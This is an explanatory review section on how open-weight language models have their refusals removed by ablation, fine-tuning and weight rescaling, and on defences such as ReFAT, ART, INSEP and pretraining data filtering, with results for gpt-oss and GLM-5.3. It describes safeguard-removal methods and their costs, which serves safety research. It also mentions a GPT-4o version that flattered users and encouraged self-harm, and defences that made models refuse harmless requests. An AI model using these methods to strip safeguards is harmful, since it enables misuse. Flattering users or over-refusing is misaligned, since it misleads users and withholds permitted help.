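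ReFAT lowered the success rate of ablation from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. Under ablation, the Llama model often opened in a friendly, compliant tone and then declined. GCG still broke it with some prompts that pushed it into Italian or slang, possibly because the researchers had calculated the direction from ordinary English requests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a successor to ReFAT that also removes the direction at random during training. Removing it too often made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

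Kuo and colleagues' own defence, ART, repeatedly applies the ablation weight edit to a copy of the model, then changes the original weights so that the edited copy would be less likely to give harmful answers. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 10% to 20%, which roughly matches the results when ART is added to another defence. On Gemma-3-1B, adding ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 80% to 64% with SEAM and from 76% to 55% with TAR. Used alone, ART lowered the rate from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11%.

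On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone reduced the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% of requests, but it did not reduce the success rate of a fine-tuning attack, which was 76.8% with ART and 76.6% without it. Adding ART to TAR helped against both attacks, but ablation still succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%.

### Longer and more varied refusals

Ordinary refusals may be easy to remove because they are so alike. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give longer refusals. "Abliteration" is a common name for ablation built into the weights. Each response gave a neutral overview of the topic, explicitly refused, and briefly explained the refusal on ethical grounds. A reply to the door question might describe how locks work in general, decline to help, and explain why entering someone's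 home without permission is wrong.

| Model | Ordinary refusals, share refused after ablation | Longer refusals, share refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Ablation did more damage to the models trained to give longer refusals, which suggests that the training had tied refusal more closely to other abilities. The share of coherent responses from the Llama model fell from 100% to 89.1%, and its MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%. But Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, and they did not test an attacker who starts the reply after the point where the refusal would normally come.

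*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why refusals can be easy to remove. In a 1-billion-parameter model, training on refusals with repetitive opening words concentrated the gradients, and with them the refusal signal, in a few dimensions. More varied openings could spread the signal out and make refusals harder to remove. Developers could easily make this change, but one small model is weak evidence that it would work on larger ones.

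### When the attacker measures the defended model again

A defence that trains against one direction may only move refusal to another, which the attacker can look for after release. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They removed a direction, recomputed the difference of averages to find a new one, removed that too, and repeated the process for up to eight rounds. They also ran an automated search over 200 weight edits and reported the most successful.

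| Defence | One round of ablation | Worst result in eight rounds | Best of 200 weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% |

Without a defence, one round succeeded on 85.1% of requests and the best weight edit on 88.7%. RepBend is another method that reshapes activations through training. Muhamed and colleagues' decoy method alters a few neurons so that harmful requests produce a strong signal unrelated to refusal, which is meant to mislead an attacker who averages activations. Applying it takes about two minutes on one GPU. The eight-round result is for a version with more varied decoys.

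All four defences nearly stopped a single round of ablation but failed on more than half of requests after repeated rounds of measurement and ablation, so they had mostly moved the weakness rather than removing it. Forcing an attacker to use more rounds still has some value, because repeated ablation damages the model. After eight rounds, the ReFAT model's conversation score had fallen from 7.37 to 4.01 out of 10, so its harmful answers were probably less useful. The other three models kept scores of about 6.

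ReFAT's resistance also comes partly from the model being more cautious overall. The ReFAT model answered only 60.4% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, while the undefended model answered 94.8%. Yu and colleagues found no such loss on the same benchmark, but they had trained on 150 of its questions, which may have inflated their result. TamperBench showed that ReFAT also does little against malicious fine-tuning.

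Protection also varies between models. With one round of ablation, Muhamed and colleagues' attack on circuit breakers succeeded 0% of the time on Yi-1.5-9B and 77.6% of the time on Qwen3-8B, though they tried only a few training settings for each defence. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences on eight models, using a score that rewards low harm and penalises lost knowledge and incoherent, evasive or overcautious answers. ReFAT scored below the undefended model on five of the eight models, and ART on two. Both ran with their published default settings, which may not suit some models.

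INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, tries to remove the signal that the attacker measures. It trains the model to reduce this quantity:

separation = (difference between average scores)² / (sum of the two variances)

The scores are the values of r · h for harmful and harmless requests. In the earlier example they averaged 7 and 2. If each set had a variance of 1, the separation would be 25/2, or 12.5. Moving the averages to 5 and 4 would reduce it to 0.5. Other terms in the loss keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

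INSEP had the best average score, 0.80, compared with 0.56 for circuit breakers and 0.47 for no defence. But the model still has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so it must rely on features that a difference of averages misses. A gradient search like the one Wollschläger and colleagues used might find them. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, so INSEP may also have only moved the weakness to those features.

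*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that refusals will be successfully removed, and its defence makes the model give attackers deceptive answers afterwards. Kuo and colleagues instead argue from their own results that robust protection will require eliminating the harmful knowledge itself.

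## Is protection more durable when the model never learned the harmful knowledge?

Protection usually lasts longer when a model never learned the harmful knowledge, but an attacker who has the right text can still undo it with little effort. In 2025, researchers removed text about hazardous biology from models' training data, and the resulting models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models defended after training. In October 2026, another team removed much of this advantage in a short attack by rescaling some of the filtered model's weights. Filtering also does little against harms that require no specialised knowledge.

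### How the filter works

Models learn most of their facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

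The filter first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers related to the WMDP-Bio test. About 8.4% of pretraining documents contained at least two of the terms. A small classifier then selected which of those documents to remove.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term search flagged. The "weak" filter used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, which included more scientific text. In that portion, the weak filter removed 5.0% of documents and the strong filter removed 9.4%.

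The term search removes a lot of harmless text. In a labelled set, it found 98% of the documents with relevant biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That 44% would probably be much lower for ordinary web text, because relevant documents made up more than a third of the labelled set. With the classifier set to a higher threshold, the two stages together removed 0.94% of pretraining documents.

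Filtering adds little computation to the training of a new model. The most compute-intensive version added 0.83% to one model's training run, which took about five days on 128 GPUs. However, a developer has to pretrain an existing model again to filter its data.

### What the filtered models lost

A model can guess many WMDP-Bio answers without seeing the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions. One leaves out the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly. The other hides the list of options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

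| Model | WMDP-Bio without guessable questions | WMDP-Bio with options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The strongly filtered model scored no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. When they were shown, it scored about ten points above chance, which could reflect either leftover knowledge or better guessing. Its general ability hardly changed.

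The researchers tested whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 practice questions, after removing any that the term search flagged. Both improved by only about two points on WMDP-Bio, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

A bigger limitation is that the unfiltered model also knew little hazardous biology. It scored 36% with the options hidden, compared with 46% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Filtering therefore had only about 12 points to remove, and it may work less well on a model that would otherwise learn far more.

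### Filtering and circuit breaking under the same attacks

O'Brien and colleagues also trained versions of the unfiltered model with representation rerouting, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. They used rerouting both alone and with latent adversarial training. They then attacked all the models, and in the longest attack they fine-tuned each one for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the test.

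| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Some protection | More protection |
| Text optimised with gradients | More protection on average | Less protection on average |
| Perturbed activations | Better with options hidden | Better on multiple choice, with latent adversarial training |
| Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text | Score unchanged | Protection quickly lost |
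| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Lasted more than ten times as long | Protection lost much sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Little protection | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning, then answer supplied | Failed | Failed |

The encyclopedia result is the best evidence that the two methods differ. Rerouting left the knowledge in the model, whereas an attacker has to teach the subject to a model trained on filtered data.

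For biology papers, O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting up to 10,000 steps, which is where their test ended. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as recovery taking up to 10,000 steps. Neither description implies that the protection would survive a longer attack.

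Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to example questions and perturbed activations, but improved its resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all. Adding deliberately false biology documents to the training data brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and raised the models' scores on several tests.

### Hazardous facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the abstract.

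Many models can now search the web, so a user may not need to find the paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model may offer little extra help, since the user could run the same search. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that human experts are better than novices at finding technical answers online, and suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still make a model with web access less useful to an attacker, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

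### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a long attack by the standards of this research, but it isn't expensive. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run that adjusts every weight would cost about $50.

O'Brien and colleagues think that finding suitable text may be the bigger obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This attack would cost less, because that figure includes the tests and because the attack text came from published papers. Collecting genuinely dangerous material could be harder, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

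Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data is easy to get. They trained protein language models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that contained no viral proteins. These models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. Filtering made them worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 GPU-hours and cost less than $80. That was roughly three to six times the computation needed for a model with 650 million parameters, so filtering might become a more serious obstacle at much larger scales. This trend is uncertain because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

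### Rescaling the filtered model

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues retested the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They first rescaled the attention layers in some versions. As described earlier, this leaves a model's outputs unchanged but can speed up or slow its learning. An attacker can do it in a single pass over the weights, without data or training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on questions from WMDP-Bio, holding out 100 for testing.

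| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling closed the whole gap on the training questions and about 59% of it on the held-out ones. In the last row, rescaling also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model still had all its knowledge. This counts against treating slow relearning as proof that a model lacks the knowledge.

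Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights were scaled, and that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their experiment is too small to support this conclusion. Each result averages three runs that differed only in the order of the examples, and the attack lasted 293 steps instead of 10,000. The attack also used plain gradient descent, and rescaling can have a different effect with other optimisers.

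The comparison also favours the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues did not test a rescaling meant to speed up learning in the unfiltered model, although an attacker would choose the best scaling for either model. If such a rescaling made the unfiltered model learn faster too, some of the gap would return.

Accuracy on held-out questions is the better measure of what the models learned, because a model can memorise the answers it trains on. The filtered model was still six points behind on this measure, but with 100 questions that is only six answers and could be chance. The test also included the guessable questions. The rescaled model scored 54.0%, which is within the range that three larger models reached without reading the questions, so it may have got better at taking the test without learning much biology.

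The experiment gives researchers a good reason to include rescaling when they test filtered models, since it adds almost nothing to an attacker's work. Repeating the 10,000-step attack with the best scaling for each model would show how much of the original advantage remains. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### Training against the removed text

Developers can also use the documents they filter out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical 20% of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

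Each model was then fine-tuned on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For the largest model, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU, and 2.09 million after filtering and suppression during pretraining. Adding suppression made the attack take about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. For the smallest model, it took only three times as many, so the method may work better on larger models.

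The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and far fewer than the 305 million in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, without learning to answer questions correctly. Suppression also made the largest model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did. Glarou and Jaggi tuned the learning rate of their attacks for each model but did not try rescaling the weights.

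### Which harms filtering can cover

Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, such as the details of a laboratory technique. It is much less useful against harmful behaviour that relies on general ability. Removing locksmiths' manuals from the training data might leave a model unable to explain how to open a locked door, but the model could still write threats, scams or harassing messages, because these take only an ordinary command of language.

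O'Brien and colleagues tested this distinction on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which was trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. Versions of the filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better on average than versions of the other, and were much easier to jailbreak with a prompt full of examples. Circuit breaking worked on both models. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to give dangerous scientific help, but not to comply with a harmful request or be abusive. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

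Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering training data strictly enough to stop a model from finding ways into a computer system might also stop it from helping the owner secure that system. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an unsolved question, along with whether models can work out dangerous facts from the text that a filter allows.

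The same review finds that filtering has worked better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics within them. It also cites a 2025 test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used for filtering, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

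## What follows for models whose weights are released?

A developer that releases a model's weights should assume that somebody will remove its refusals, because no defence tested so far reliably prevents this. The danger of the release then depends mostly on what the model can do without its refusals. OpenAI tried to measure this danger before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and judged the added risk small. A year later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which writes working cyberattacks almost as often as a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to publish. Few developers report running tests like OpenAI's, and people disagree about whether anyone should release such capable models.

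### A decision the developer can't take back

A company that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could take down the official copy, but anyone who already had the file could keep using and sharing it.

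A company that keeps its model's weights private can also see how customers use the model. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic describes cases of people misusing Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and says it disrupted each one. Anthropic also invites security researchers to report ways around the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The developer of a downloaded model gets no record of how people use it. If the developer hears about a jailbreak, it can fix only later versions.

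The same defence therefore protects a closed model better than a released one. Suppose it stops 999 out of 1,000 jailbreak prompts. On a closed model, an attacker without gradients has to find a prompt that works by trial and error, while the company watches the failed attempts and can close the account. If a prompt works, the company can train the model against it. Someone with a downloaded copy can search in private, use gradients, and keep using whatever works, because nobody else can change that copy.

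A company that offers fine-tuning as a service lets customers alter the model but keeps the weights. It can screen the training examples, test the altered model, and decline to run it if it no longer refuses harmful requests. Screening isn't enough by itself. Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and detecting disguised training data remains an unsolved problem. Testing the altered model doesn't depend on spotting bad examples, though it could miss harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase.

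### How much ability the refusals were hiding

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap between open models and copies whose refusals they had removed, either by directional ablation or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Removing refusals raised compliance to as much as 95% but barely changed the models' knowledge of the subject.

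The gap grew with model size because larger models contain more knowledge. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If both models complied with 95% of requests after the attack, their scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance rate) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. If both complied with 5% before the attack, they would score about 0.03 and 0.04, so a developer who tested only the intact models would see almost no difference between them.

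This score probably understates how much size matters, because it doesn't correct for guessing. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, accuracy doubles from 30 points for the smallest Llama model to 60 for the largest. But multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, and none of the models had a defence designed to resist tampering.

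Larger models also lost less quality when fine-tuned. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while ablation had little effect at any size tested. The researchers lacked the hardware to run ablation on the 405-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned a compressed version instead.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that the model's refusals would fail and tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe these tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, which is probably better than what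 most attackers have.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to 0% and, with a little tuning, left its scores on general tests such as GPQA intact. They then trained separate versions to be good at biology and at hacking.

The biology version was trained to search the web, answer public and private sets of biology questions, and find mistakes that another model, o3, had inserted into laboratory procedures. On one test, which asks for long written answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The biology version beat the experts' score of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

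OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model, because it had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web access.

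Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles made little difference. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. On simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The test is a good example for other developers because its conclusion doesn't depend on the model still refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. But the team may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try retraining the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also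 didn't fine-tune the other open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing each release only with existing open models. If every new model were three points more capable than the last, each would add little risk, but ten releases would raise capability by 30 points. They therefore say developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

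### What developers have reported since

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. The developers of six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages, and only gpt-oss came with results from tampering tests. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing the results, but outsiders can't use unpublished results to decide whether a model is safe to build on.

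According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. It then released them under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell the model. In an August 2026 news report, Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai said it had added safeguards, including systems to screen requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is part of the downloaded model.

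Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3's safeguards for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the same research, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

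GLM-5.3's abilities make this more serious than it would have been for gpt-oss. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had chosen not to release publicly, did so in 56. On a related test, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, scored zero.

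Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in the result. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was strong at hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. A year earlier, gpt-oss had scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks, although the tests are not directly comparable.

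Open models are now only months behind closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the open model GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, which was six months old, and its hacking ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, which was four months old. A company that withholds a dangerous model can therefore expect a comparable open one fairly soon.

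### Models with the refusals already removed

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to attack one themselves. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Some may be versions of the same original, so the number of distinct models could be much lower, but the count still suggests that removing refusals has become routine.

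Companies also sell such models. On 31 August 2026 a start-up called Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, according to SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「說不說」模型* (2026). The company says the model keeps the original's reasoning and programming abilities, and still won't produce sexual content involving children or text about self-harm. On its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, it advertises to security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. Because Abliteration runs the model on its own computers, it could monitor customers or block some requests, but it promises not to retain their data by default.

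A defence that only makes removal more expensive is worth much less when people can share the stripped model. If one person spends $1,200 removing the defence from GLM-5.3 and a thousand others download the result, the average cost is about $1.20 each. Making the attack ten times as expensive would raise that to $12. A defence would have to deter nearly everyone with the skill and money to remove it, because everyone else can download a single stripped copy.

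This gives hosting sites some influence. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but mass distribution is a different matter. Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In October it took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up another by the same creator, which users could download after accepting conditions. The company didn't explain why it treated the two versions differently.

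A ban on all such models would also affect legitimate users, such as security testers whose requests look like an attacker's. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, argues that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose team discovered the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

Enforcement would be difficult as well. Sites could look for altered copies of banned models using watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's weights or outputs that identify it. But ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make current watermarks undetectable. With current methods, working out which models on Hugging Face came from which others would take millions of weight comparisons. Sites will probably remove the openly advertised copies first, which would make stripped models harder to find but wouldn't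 stop people from sharing them privately.

### Disagreements about release

Anthropic argues for giving defenders a head start. It released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues say this gave defenders time before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 came about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its most capable hacking models. Its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3's launch by warning about open models with advanced hacking skills.

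Z.ai objects that this leaves a few companies in control of the best defensive tools, when small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need them too. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but think its weak safeguards substantially increase what attackers can do. Both claims can be true, because the ability to find a flaw is useful for both fixing it and exploiting it. A head start mainly helps the defenders who are chosen for it.

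Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks the danger has been exaggerated. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), he argued in October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model more than a month after its release, and that this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly known attack is evidence against an immediate disaster but little more, because attackers who run the model on their own computers leave no records with its developer, and investigators may never learn which model they used.

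Openness has benefits beyond cybersecurity. Vonk, who often argues for running models locally, points out that nobody can withdraw a model that runs on your own computer, raise its price or quietly change it. Open weights also make safety research possible. Outside researchers found the weaknesses in circuit breakers, RepNoise and TAR because they could download the defended models and attack them.

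*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls for a mix of open and closed models rather than a general ban, with tampering tests and gradual release to reduce the risks. A developer might begin with a small group of testers, or offer fine-tuning while keeping the weights private. During such a trial, the developer would have a reason not to block harmful training data, which is to see what people might do with the released model.

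Developers could also let users download most of the model but keep some layers on the developer's servers. Users would then need those servers to generate every token, which would slow the model down. Attackers might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how hard this would be for large models. Encrypting the whole model so that it can run only with the developer's help is even less practical, because current methods work only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters.

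Filtering training data can still limit a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but OpenAI's filtering seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and found no clear loss of biology knowledge. Halving the data may have left enough for gpt-oss to learn from.

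Governments have done little to settle these disagreements. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for checking major developers' new models before release. SUN MEDIA reports that the framework doesn't cover open models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing whether or not they release the weights, but the article requiring this doesn't mention fine-tuning.

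### What imperfect defences still offer

A defence that fails against a deliberate attacker can still limit accidental damage from fine-tuning. In TamperBench, for example, contrastive training somewhat limited the harm from benign fine-tuning. Someone who adapts a model for an ordinary purpose may also be willing to help preserve the defence by mixing safety examples into the training data and checking that the model still refuses harmful requests before anyone else uses it.

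These defences also help when a company runs an open model for customers who can only send prompts, and the company can add a probe or a filter for more protection. Some attackers may develop their prompts on a downloaded copy, but many users won't make that effort. OpenAI's approach to the release decision is safer. It assesses what the model could do with its refusals removed, and releases the model only if that risk is acceptable.
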